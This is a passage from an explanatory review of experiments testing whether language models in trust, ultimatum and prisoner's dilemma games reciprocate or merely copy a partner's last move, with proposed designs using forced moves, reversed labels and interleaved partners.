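| Points sent | Receiver then holds | Copies the number sent, or repays the cost | Equalises earnings | Matches the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 (17%) | 8 (33%) | 12 (50%) |
| 8 | 36 | 8 (22%) | 16 (44%) | 24 (67%) |
| 12 | 48 | 12 (25%) | 24 (50%) | 36 (75%) |

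In single games, the three chatbots returned between 23% and 32% of their points on average, compared with 17% for 82 women who played the same game in an earlier experiment. These averages can't show whether the chatbots were reciprocating, because a receiver that always returned a quarter of its points, whatever the sender did, would fall in the same range.

The repeated games are more informative because Ou and colleagues estimated how the share returned changed with the share of its 12 points that the sender sent. The table shows the increase in the share returned, in percentage points, when the share sent rose by 10 percentage points. Both kinds of repeated game lasted up to six rounds, but a die roll could end the second kind early.

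| Receiver | Six rounds | Could end early |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | not tested |
| Claude | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bard | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

ChatGPT-4 came close to returning a fixed share in the six-round game, which is neither copying nor reciprocity. Bard returned a smaller share to more trusting partners when the game could end early. Claude returned a larger share to more trusting partners in both games, but the increase was much smaller than people's. Copying the number sent would also raise the share slightly, from 17% to 25% across the three amounts above, so Claude's result doesn't rule out copying.

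Ou and colleagues had each chatbot play both sides of five repeated games in every request. The chatbot may have settled on a pattern of returns for the whole set of games instead of reacting to each transfer, which would make its returns vary less with the transfers.

Instructions mattered more than the partner's behaviour. In single games, chatbots told to be selfish returned 0–17% of their points, and those told to be unselfish returned 37–50%. Changing the instruction had at least twice as much effect as changing the model.

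More recent studies cover newer models but mostly report averages. Affonso gives each of 25 models a trust index, from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. He compares these scores with the behavior of people, who send about half their money as trustors and return about 37% of the tripled amount as trustees. Such an index can show that one model is more trusting or generous than another, but not whether a model repays a large investment better than a small one.

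Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested how much 20 models predict a trustee will return. They showed a model the results of five earlier pairs and asked it to predict the share that a new trustee would return. They then used the prediction to generate five new results, showed the model those, and repeated this 30 times so that the predictions came to reflect the model's prior expectations instead of the starting examples. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to human behaviour, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do. A model's predictions about others may not match its own behaviour.

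Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the trustee itself after seeing the result of one earlier pair. They compared its returns with predictions that combined that result with different starting assumptions about trustees. Predictions that started by treating every share as equally likely, and so relied only on the example, had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4.1's returns. Adding the model's own expectations raised this only to 0.82. This suggests that GPT-4.1 largely followed what another trustee had done, which would be conformity or copying rather than reciprocity towards the trustor. Unequal roles keep a model from copying its partner's action, but it can still copy someone else in its own role if the prompt shows an example.

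### Changing what cooperation costs

Researchers can also keep the roles equal and change the payoffs. A model that only copies its partner's last move doesn't use the payoffs, so its answers should stay the same.

Pal and colleagues did this with the five models described earlier. They set the payoffs so that one number, x, controlled the cost of cooperating:

| | Partner plays L | Partner plays R |
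|---|---|---|
| Model plays L (cooperates) | 10 | 0 |
| Model plays R (defects) | 10 + x | x |

The model loses x points by cooperating and gives its partner 10, whatever the partner does. This is a donation game with a benefit of 10, except that both players also receive x points regardless of what they do. The researchers ran it with x set to every whole number from 0 to 10. When x is 0, the model loses nothing by cooperating. When x is 10, cooperating only moves points from one player to the other, so mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection.

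The models' answers after mutual defection changed the most. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model then returned to cooperation, for seven of the eleven costs.

| Model | x = 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 36 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 47 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 37 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
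| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 48 | 50 | 43 | 36 | 19 | 13 |
| Pure last-move copier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four models became less willing to restart cooperation as the cost of cooperating rose. Claude's answer in each of the four situations stayed the same at every cost from 0 to 9. At a cost of 10, it switched to defecting after mutual defection, so its answers matched tit-for-tat.

Claude was evidently using the payoffs, though only to decide whether cooperation was worthwhile at all. After mutual defection, it changed its answer exactly at the cost where mutual cooperation stopped being worth more than mutual defection, so that restarting cooperation would gain nothing. A copier would have played R after mutual defection at every cost. Claude's answers at a cost of 10, taken alone, would look like copying.

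When the cost is 0, a player can't save any points in that round by defecting. After being exploited, Claude and GPT-4o still defected all 50 times, Gemini 48 times and GPT-5 46 times, while Llama always cooperated. The models that defected may have been punishing the partner, trying to change its future behaviour, or copying its R.

GPT-4o also defected all 50 times after exploiting a partner who had cooperated, and Gemini did so 46 times. The partner had just given the model 10 points, and the model could have given 10 back without losing any points. Neither copying nor outcome-based reciprocity can explain this. Both models were following something close to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that has just scored well.

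Some reactions to the cost did not make sense. After being exploited, Llama cooperated 50 times at a cost of 0, 13 times at 2, 30 times at 3 and 5 times at 5. It cooperated 47 times at 10, the highest cost, where cooperation created no extra value.

Even a sensible reaction to the cost is not evidence of reciprocity. The favour was worth 10 points in every version, so an outcome-based reciprocator that always gives back what it received would not react to the cost, and neither would a copier. The models that cooperated less as the cost rose may have been strategic cooperators, or reciprocators willing to give up only so many points to return a favour. Changing the benefit would be more informative. If the partner's L gave the model 10 points in some prompts and took 10 away in others, with the effects of the model's own moves held constant, a reciprocator would react differently in the two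 cases and a copier would not.

### Changing the numbers without changing the game

Before attributing a model's reaction to the incentives, researchers need to know how it reacts when the payoff numbers change but the incentives don't. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, because each player still ranks the outcomes in the same order and the cost of cooperating is still the same fraction of the benefit. If a player behaves differently when the payoffs are stated in cents instead of dollars, the incentives can't be the reason.

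Han and colleagues ran a test of this kind with ten sizes of penalty. In the basic version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by factors ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten versions.

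| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |

The difference between the highest and lowest values is positive even when the values vary only by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the penalty sizes among the games 2,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. For all five models, the actual difference was larger than chance would explain.

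The models reacted differently to larger numbers. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary in size. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative, while Qwen became slightly less so. An average over the five models hides much of this, because their changes partly cancel out.

Small fractions changed how models responded to instructions. When no penalty was larger than 1, Claude cooperated 22 percentage points less often when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. With larger penalties, it cooperated 21 points more often when told it was cooperative. Gemini showed the same reversal.

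Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, though the experiment couldn't separate them. Decimals such as 0.02 are less common in text than whole numbers and break into different tokens, which fits the finding that most of the change occurred at small penalty sizes. The story about a criminal interrogation stayed the same while the penalties grew or shrank, so the story's influence relative to that of the penalties may have changed. Training by the developers, or a distorted version of how people react to high stakes, could also contribute.

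A model's sensitivity to payoffs therefore doesn't show by itself that it is reciprocating, because it may be reacting to how the numbers look. This casts less doubt on the results from Pal and colleagues, who used only whole numbers from 0 to 20, than it would on an experiment with fractions. But Llama's erratic answers could well have come from the numbers themselves.

Tests of reciprocity should include a control that rescales every payoff. If doubling only the benefit of a partner's gift raised the model's return rate by 20 percentage points, and doubling every payoff raised it by 15, most of the first effect could be a reaction to larger numbers. In the token test, a token worth half a point introduces a fraction, so it would be safer to multiply all the amounts by ten. The partner would then send 40 points, the model would receive 120, and each token would be worth 5. A model that copies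 the number sent would return 40 tokens, and one that matches the benefit would return 24.

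## Does it matter whether the partner chose the move?

Changing the payoffs can show whether a model responds to the benefit it received. Another test keeps the benefit the same and changes how it came about. A partner may give the model 3 points by choice, because the rules allowed no other move, or because the software drew the move at random. A model that copies the last move would answer L in all three cases, whereas one that reciprocates intentions would return the benefit only in the first.

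### How economists measure kindness

In 1993, the economist Matthew Rabin proposed that the kindness of an act depends on what the person could have done instead. As Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer (2024), in *Reciprocity models revisited*, explain, the reference point is halfway between the most and the least that the partner could have given the player. The simplest formula is the one Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger later used:

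kindness = points given − ½ × (most the partner could have given + least the partner could have given)

The calculation leaves out wasteful options, meaning those the partner could have replaced with something better for one player and no worse for the other. Suppose the partner gives 3 points at a cost of 1, and giving 5 points would cost 2:

| Partner's options | Halfway point | Kindness of giving 3 |
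|---|---|---|
| Give 3 or nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Give 3 (no alternative) | 3 | 0 |
| Give 3 or 5 | 4 | −1 |

The same 3 points are therefore kind, neutral or unkind, depending on the alternatives. Kindness then enters the player's utility, which is the quantity the player tries to make as large as possible:

utility = own points + s × (kindness of the partner's move) × (kindness of the player's reply)

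Here s measures how much the player cares about reciprocity. The product is positive if both moves are kind or both are unkind, so the player gains from matching the partner's kindness or unkindness.

Suppose the partner freely gave 3 points, and the player can either give up 1 point so that the partner gets 3 or keep everything. Giving has a kindness of 1.5 and keeping has a kindness of −1.5. Apart from the points already received, the player's utility is −1 + 2.25s from giving and −2.25s from keeping, so the player gives if s is above 2/9. If the partner had no alternative, the partner's gift has a kindness of 0 and both terms in s become 0. The player then only loses a point by giving, so the player keeps everything however large s is.

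This example leaves out what the players expect of each other, which the full models include. Rabin's model covers two players who choose at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extend it to any number of players who move in turn and revise their beliefs about one another as the game goes on.

Other models treat the partner's choice differently. A player who only dislikes unequal outcomes responds the same way whether or not the partner had a choice. Falk and Fischbacher's model multiplies the gap between the two players' payoffs by an intention factor, which is 1 for a fully intentional act and usually lower if the partner could not have done better for the player. In David Levine's 1998 model, a player treats a partner better if the partner seems altruistic. A forced move reveals nothing about the partner's character, so this player would also respond to it less. Forced moves therefore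 can't distinguish repaying a choice from rewarding good character, but either would differ from copying.

### The same offer with different alternatives

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) found that responders rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered.

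Hinz and colleagues tested this with 427 student responders in twelve versions of the game. In each version, the responders decided whether to accept 8/2, a split that gave the proposer 8 units and the responder 2. The table compares their decisions with the two leading measures of intention.

| Proposer's other options | Kindness of 8/2 (halfway formula) | Intention factor of 8/2 (Falk and Fischbacher) | Rejections out of 427 |
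|---|---|---|---|
| 9/1 | 0.5 | Varies by person, 0 to 1 | 137 |
| None | 0 | Varies by person, 0 to 1 | 152 |
| 7/3 | −0.5 | 1 | 235 |
| 4/3 | −0.5 | 1 | 231 |
| 3/4 | −1 | At least 5/6 | 209 |
| 5/5 | −1.5 | 1 | 245 |
| 3/7 | −2.5 | At least 1/3 | 204 |
| 10/0, 9/1, 6/4 | 0 | 1 | 205 |
| 10/0, 9/1, 5/5 | −0.5 | 1 | 214 |
| 9/1, 7/3, 6/4 | −0.5 | 1 | 251 |
| 9/1, 7/3, 5/5 | −1 | 1 | 260 |
| 7/3, 6/4, 5/5 | −1.5 | 1 | 263 |

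The proposer's alternatives clearly mattered. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, 245 people rejected 8/2, compared with 152 when the proposer had no alternative. But those 152 people gave up their own 2 units to undo an outcome that nobody had chosen, so dislike of the outcome alone could explain more than half of the rejections when an equal split was possible.

Neither measure predicted the pattern well. By the halfway formula, 8/2 is least kind when the alternative is 3/7, but fewer people rejected it then than when the alternative was 7/3. Responders may have found it understandable that the proposer did not take the smaller share. Falk and Fischbacher's factor allows for this, and it better predicted rejections when the proposer had two offers to choose from. However, the factor is 1 in all five versions with four offers, even though rejections in those versions ranged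 from 205 to 263. About half of the responders rejected 8/2 when two of the other offers were worse for them, and about 60% rejected it when at most one was worse.

Individual responses were no more regular. The halfway formula fitted all twelve decisions for 114 responders, and Falk and Fischbacher's model did so for 220. Hinz and colleagues suggest combining the two by comparing each offer with the median of the available offers. They also acknowledge that they excluded some of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's predictions, in which both players expect meanness and return it.

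So a language model's answers shouldn't have to fit either formula to count as reciprocity. Researchers could give a model the same offer while varying what else the partner could have offered, then check whether the model rejects the offer more often when the alternatives were better. The model can't copy the partner's move in this test, because the partner makes an offer and the model only answers "accept" or "reject". Unusual amounts, such as 41 and 12 points, would make it harder for the model to recall published results about the 8/2 offer.

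### Forced trust and random offers

People also respond to whether the partner chose the move when the move helps them. *Assigning Intentions* reports a trust game in which 21 of 33 second movers cooperated after the first mover chose to trust them, compared with 8 of 24 people in a dictator game, where nobody had trusted them first.

*Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* reports that McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, found essentially the same pattern when they required first movers to trust. The groups were small, but the difference was large. About a third of people cooperated when they had no act of trust to repay, and about two thirds did when they had one.

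Random draws are another way to remove the partner's choice. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity* (Schug, Takagishi and colleagues, 2016) describes an ultimatum experiment that Sally Blount published in 1995. The offer came from the other player, a neutral third party or a roulette wheel. Responders were more likely to reject an unfair offer if the other player had made it. The paper also describes a game in which players could give points to a partner or take them away. People rewarded generous moves and punished selfish ones when the partner had chosen them, but did neither when a die had determined the move.

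These designs need little change for a language model. In the token version of the trust game, one prompt could state that the partner chose to send 4 points and could have sent none. Another could state that the rules required the partner to send 4, and a third that software picked the 4 at random. The number and the benefit are the same in all three prompts, so a model that copies the number or matches the benefit should return the same amount each time.

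### When noise changes the move

Chance can also reverse a move that the partner did choose. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2013) studied this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained either 3 or 8, depending on the session. The software reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8, and the game continued after each round with probability 7/8. Players always saw the move that took effect, and in some sessions they also saw the move their partner had chosen.

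Players who can't see intentions have to guess them. Suppose a partner intends to cooperate in 90% of rounds. The probability that a recorded defection was an accident is:

(0.9 × 1/8) / (0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 7/8) = 0.56

More than half of this partner's recorded defections are accidents. A player who retaliates against all of them will often punish a partner who meant to cooperate, which can start a long run of retaliation.

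Showing the intended moves raised cooperation to about the level that people reached without any errors:

| Benefit to the partner | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When the partner's intended move differed from the recorded one, the player's next move matched the intended move 82% of the time. A player that only copied the partner's last move would have matched the recorded move instead.

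Some players considered both what their partner intended and what their partner did. When the benefit was 3 points, about 15% followed a punitive strategy, counting an accidental defection as a defection but giving no credit for accidental cooperation. When the benefit was 8 points, about 19% followed a tolerant strategy, retaliating only if the partner had intended to defect and had done so.

These results don't establish intention-based reciprocity, because a selfish player in a repeated game should also pay attention to intentions. The partner's intended move predicts their next move better than the actual one does. Rand and colleagues point out that players can earn the highest equilibrium payoff by ignoring accidents.

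People gave more weight to outcomes in one-off games, where their choices could not affect later rounds. Rand and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness and Levine in which 59% of people rewarded a well-intentioned partner when the outcome was good, but only 28% did when it was bad.

### Prompts that change the reason for a move

The table turns these experiments into prompts for a donation game in which L means "give" and R means "keep" for both players. The prompts have not been run. The last column assumes that the model gives only to repay a kind choice.

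| What the prompt states | Last-move copier | Outcome-based reciprocator | Intention-based reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner chose L and could have chosen R | L | L | L |
| The rules allowed the partner to play only L | L | L | R |
| The software drew L at random for the partner | L | L | R |
| The partner chose R, but an error changed it to L | L | L | R |
| The partner chose L, but an error changed it to R | R | R | L |

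The prompt should also state that this is the model's last decision and that the two players won't meet again. Otherwise, a strategic cooperator would also treat chosen and forced moves differently, because a forced move provides no information about what the partner will do next.

Researchers could then compare how much the model responds to chosen and forced moves. Suppose it gives 90% of the time after a chosen L and 10% after a chosen R, but 70% after a forced L and 30% after a forced R. The partner's move changes the rate by 80 percentage points when it is chosen and by 40 when it is forced. Half of the response therefore depends on the partner having chosen the move. The other half could be copying or outcome-based reciprocity.

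The prompts with errors have an added complication because they contain both letters. A model that repeats the letter the partner intended would give the same answers as an intention-based reciprocator. Running the test with both ordinary and reversed labels solves this. Suppose the partner intended to give, but an error changed the move to "keep":

| Rule | Ordinary labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
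| Copies the recorded letter | Keeps | Gives |
| Copies the intended letter | Gives | Keeps |
| Outcome-based reciprocity | Keeps | Keeps |
| Intention-based reciprocity | Gives | Gives |

It also matters who reports the partner's intention. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players in a noisy repeated game announce their intended moves. Most messages were honest, but most players lied at least occasionally. If the partner reports its own intention in the prompt, a model may ignore the report because it could be a lie. The prompt should therefore present the intended move as a fact recorded by the software.

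The sentence about the forced move could also affect the answer regardless of its content, as the sentence about the game's ending seemed to do with Llama. A control prompt could include a similar sentence about something irrelevant, such as the software choosing the partner's screen name.

### Errors, deviations and apologies in studies of models

Several studies have shown how language models or their strategies perform after errors or betrayals, but a study can include these events without testing whether the models respond to the partner's intention.

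Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into computer programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, some with a 10% chance that each move would be reversed. The cooperative and neutral strategies generally began by cooperating and then followed something close to tit-for-tat. This design tests how well a strategy copes with mistakes, but it doesn't separate intention from outcome, because the programs used the history of play and had no information about why each move occurred.

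In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied Gemini agents that competed for a shared resource or chose how much to produce for a market. They estimated how much weight each agent gave to the other agents' payoffs. This weight fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent departed from the cooperative level. Their equation for the weight includes the size of the departure, the number of rounds left and whether the agents could observe one another, but not whether the opponent had a choice. One of their prompts told the agent to match low bids and punish exploitation, so agents given that prompt may have retaliated only because they were told to.

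*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), a study of apologies, comes closer to the question. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, each playing against a copy of itself. The prompt gave the result of the previous round and asked both copies whether they wanted to apologise. Each copy then received the other's decision and message before choosing its next move.

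After one GPT-5.5 agent defected against the other and apologised, the exploited agent cooperated about 66% of the time. The figure was 46% for Gemini and 21% for Mistral. An agent that only copied its partner's last move would have defected every time, so copying alone can't explain these results. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, so there are too few defections without an apology to tell whether apologising made a difference.

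Claude apologised less consistently. The agent it had exploited cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one. But Claude decided when to apologise, so the payoffs or the earlier history may have affected both the apology and the other agent's response. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore treat the difference as an association, not an effect of apologising.

The apologies also don't separate intention from outcome, because the prompts described every earlier move as chosen. An apology for a deliberate defection may suggest that the other agent will cooperate next time, which gives a strategic cooperator a reason to try again.

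In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty. If the apologising agent has a penalty of 0 and the other has 10, taking over 5 leaves both with 5, although the record still shows a defection. An exploited agent that cooperates because of this compensation isn't copying the last move, but it could be responding either to its lower penalty or to its partner's decision to compensate it. After one agent had defected, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude or Mistral.

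To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign the apologies and transfers at random. They would also need to vary whether the agent chose to defect or an error changed its move, and whether the agent or the software chose the transfer.

### Could a model have learned to excuse accidents?

If a model responds differently to a chosen L and a forced L, it can't simply be copying the letter. If it responds the same way to both, it may be copying, repaying the outcome, or overlooking the explanation. The 152 students who rejected 8/2 when the proposer had no alternative were responding to an outcome, and they had no move to copy. Schug and colleagues also cite research on participants aged 10 to 20, in which the younger ones were more likely to reject unfair offers that nobody had intended. Researchers therefore still need a test, such as the one with reversed labels, to tell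 whether a model that ignores intentions is copying the move or repaying the outcome.

A model that responds to intentions may have learned from its training text how people are expected to treat accidents. In stories, apologies and court judgments, people often treat accidental harm more leniently than deliberate harm. The model could have learned that words such as "accident" usually lead to forgiveness, without working out which moves the partner could have made. It would still be doing more than copying the last move, but it might fail in situations that people rarely write about.

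Researchers could test this without using any of the familiar words. Suppose the partner chooses one of two boxes, and the software draws a ticket from it to set the partner's move. Box 1 holds nine L tickets and one R ticket, while Box 2 holds one L ticket and nine R tickets. An L gives the model 3 points and an R gives it none, so the model gets an average of 2.7 points from Box 1 and 0.3 from Box 2. The midpoint is 1.5, so the kindness of choosing Box 1 is 1.2 and the kindness of choosing Box 2 is −1.2, whichever ticket the software draws.

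An intention-based reciprocator would respond to which box the partner chose, while a copier or an outcome-based reciprocator would respond to the ticket drawn from it. Researchers could also make the boxes more alike by putting six L tickets in one and four in the other. The kindness of choosing the better box would then fall to 0.3, so a model that considers the alternatives should respond less strongly to the choice.

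Another version could let the partner switch off errors before the game without giving up any payoff. If the partner leaves them on and an error then harms the model, the harm is an accident, but one the partner could have prevented. A model that has only learned to excuse accidents would respond as it does to an unavoidable error.

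## Does the model remember which partner did what?

In a game with one partner, the latest move in the record always belongs to the player who will receive the reply, but with a second partner it may not. Suppose a model plays the donation game with A, who gives, then with B, who keeps, and then meets A again. The model will keep if it copies the latest move, which was B's, but give if it tracks what each partner did, because A gave.

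An interleaved design extends this to many rounds, with the partners in random order. Each partner's moves should also be random. If A always gave and B always kept, researchers couldn't tell whether the model was responding to A's last move or had settled on giving to A regardless of what A did.

### Six rounds worked by hand

In this short sequence, both players in a round move at the same time. The three middle columns list the possible influences on the model's move.

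| Round | Partner and move | This partner's last move (P) | Latest move by anyone (L) | Model's own last move (O) | Model's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gives | – | – | – | Gives |
| 2 | B keeps | – | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| 3 | A keeps | Gives | Keeps | Gives | Gives |
| 4 | A gives | Keeps | Keeps | Gives | Keeps |
| 5 | B keeps | Keeps | Gives | Keeps | Keeps |
| 6 | A gives | Gives | Keeps | Keeps | Gives |

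Rounds 1 and 2 drop out because the model has not met those partners before. In the other four, the model's move matches P every time, L only in round 4, and O in rounds 3 and 5. A regression puts a number on each influence, with giving counted as 1 and keeping as 0:

model's move = a + b_P × P + b_L × L + b_O × O

The four rounds give four equations:

- Round 3: a + b_P + b_O = 1
- Round 4: a + b_O = 0
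- Round 5: a + b_L = 0
- Round 6: a + b_P = 1

Subtracting the equation for round 4 from the one for round 3 gives b_P = 1. The equation for round 6 then gives a = 0, so b_L and b_O are also 0. This model responds only to its current partner's last move. Over a longer sequence, a model that copied the latest move would have b_L = 1, and b_P and b_O would be 0.

Four equations with four unknowns fit perfectly, so a real experiment needs many more rounds to show how certain the estimates are. Rounds like the fourth, in which the same partner appears twice in a row, can't separate tracking from copying because P and L are identical. With two partners in random order, that happens half the time. Researchers could also add a term for the model's last move towards the same partner, since a model may just keep treating A as it did before.

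### Delaying the chance to respond

A delayed design separates the partner's move from the model's chance to repay it. The model might reply to A several rounds later, or after an unrelated task such as correcting the spelling in a page of text. The whole prompt should stay the same length whether the delay is short or long, because length alone may change a model's behaviour. The spelling task can therefore appear in both versions, before A's move for a short delay and between A's move and the question for a long one.

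Inserting an unrelated task after A's move shows how far back in the prompt the move can be and still influence the model. This test can't separate copying from reciprocity, because A's move is still the latest move in the prompt. Researchers should therefore compare 300 words of spelling corrections with 300 words of rounds against B. If A's move loses its influence in both cases, distance is the likely cause. If it loses its influence only after the rounds against B, the model may be copying the latest move or confusing the two partners.

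### Copying cued by a partner's name

A model could pass the interleaved test by finding the last entry for "A" and repeating the letter that follows, much as an induction head would. It would not need any notion of owing A something. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that language models use several methods to retrieve an item tied to another item in the prompt. In one, which it calls lexical, the model finds the group that contains the given item and outputs the other member. In a game record, the model would use the name "A" to retrieve A's last letter.

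Crossing the interleaved design with reversed labels exposes this shortcut. Suppose A played X, meaning "give", and B then played Y, meaning "keep". In the reversed version, Y means "give" for the model. The model now meets A again:

| Rule | Ordinary labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the latest letter, Y | Keeps | Gives |
| Copies A's last letter, X | Gives | Keeps |
| Copies the latest action | Keeps | Keeps |
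| Repays A | Gives | Gives |

Each rule produces a different pair of answers. As with a single partner, reversed labels can't detect a model that repeats A's last action, so the test still needs unequal roles. None of the language-model studies discussed below combines interleaved partners with reversed labels, so the crossed test is still only a proposal.

The layout of the record also matters. *Mixing Mechanisms* covers retrieval by position as well as by name, and A's last move appears in a different place in a chronological list than in one grouped by partner. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the format of the memory in a repeated prisoner's dilemma while keeping the game the same. An interleaved test should also vary the format without changing the game.

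### How well people keep track of several partners

People often forget the move they would need to reciprocate. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) showed 216 participants the names and photographs of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners, who cooperated or defected at random. Each time a partner reappeared, participants had to recall what he had done last time, and they earned €0.05 for a correct answer. They were wrong 9.5% of the time with 5 partners, 22.5% with 10 and 24.0% with 15. The error rate was below 10% when the same partner appeared twice in a row, but it doubled when one other partner appeared in between.

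Since a guess is right half the time, an error rate of 24% means that participants were guessing in about half the trials. When Stevens and colleagues gave simulated players the same rate of forgetting, tit-for-tat died out and only 6.2% of interactions involved cooperation. The participants did not choose whether to cooperate, so the experiment shows how well people could follow tit-for-tat with many partners but not whether they would try to.

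Memory can also change the strategy a person uses. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play either continuously or with a game of Memory after each round. Without interruptions, most students used strategies similar to win-stay, lose-shift, and the rest used generous tit-for-tat. With interruptions, more students used generous tit-for-tat, which depends only on the partner's last move. A distracting task can therefore make players look more like they are copying the last move, so a delayed test should include an easy task as well as a demanding one.

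*A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* (Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the full interleaved design. The analysis covered 83 people who each played 180 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, usually with a randomly chosen member of a changing group. Participants believed they were playing with other people, but computer programs made their partners' moves. Participants repeated the current partner's last choice 70% of the time. They did so less often in larger groups and when more rounds had passed since they last met that partner.

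Cooperation nevertheless rose with group size. To explain this, Zajkowski and colleagues modelled a player's confidence in remembering the partner's last choice after d rounds as:

confidence = 0.5 + 0.5 × k^d

If k is 0.9, the player's confidence is 0.95 after one round and 0.67 after ten. At 0.5 the player is guessing, so the partner's actual choice no longer matters and the player falls back on their usual tendency. People cooperated more often than not, so forgetting made them more cooperative overall. The data supported this explanation over one in which larger groups directly make people kinder. But the researchers counted any repetition of a partner's last choice as reciprocity, so a player who copied whatever choice they associated with a face would score just as highly.

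People can also respond to a partner's behavior after a delay. In *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?*, participants in a later task cooperated more with partners who had previously cooperated than with cheaters or new players.

### Long records and changing partners in studies of models

A move that is still in the prompt is available to the model, though the model may fail to find it. But many agents are shown only the most recent part of the record. If a model's partner is drawn at random from ten each round and its prompt covers the last ten rounds, the chance that a given partner appears in none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In those cases, even a model that would reciprocate has no record of how that partner behaved.

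A longer record can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds and varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds with two earlier rounds in the prompt and in 20.6% with 80. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* reports that people, too, cooperated most with a memory of two rounds.

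To find out whether the prompt's length or its content had lowered cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced the first 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. The last two rounds were still real, so a model that used only the last move would not have changed its behavior. The models were therefore using the older rounds, but they may have been either trusting a partner with a good record or repeating the most common move in the text.

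Removing the written reasoning generally reduced the harm from long histories. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. This doesn't rule out copying as a cause of the decline in cooperation, because two players who always cooperate leave no defections in the record to copy.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) changed an opponent's strategy partway through a game. In their table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adjust, compared with 5.4 for people. A last-move copier would have followed the new strategy after one round. But the comparison included only ten people, and in their introduction they report the opposite, that models adapted more slowly.

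These experiments kept the same players together throughout each game. In one setting of *CoopEval* (2026), models change partners at random every round and see information about each new partner's past. Liu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that cooperation declines further when partners vary. The models may have had trouble tracking their partners, or they may have had less reason to cooperate, since a player who rarely meets the same partner gains less from that partner's goodwill.

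Giving the model a partner's name and record is not enough to test direct reciprocity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) told donors the recipient's name and past behaviour but never paired the same two agents twice. Donors could therefore reward a good reputation, but they had no earlier favour from the recipient to return.

A lower rate of cooperation with bad partners also does not show that a model tracks who did what. *SODE* (2026), for example, measures how much less often an agent cooperates after its partner exploits it than after both cooperate. Like the reciprocity index, this measure is highest for an agent that copies its partner's last move.

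### Failing to recall and failing to reciprocate

If a model keeps after A gave, it may have lost track of A's gift, or it may have tracked it and not repaid it. The simplest check is to ask the model, in a separate request, what A did last time. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) used questions of this kind to check comprehension, including one about which action a given player chose in a given round.

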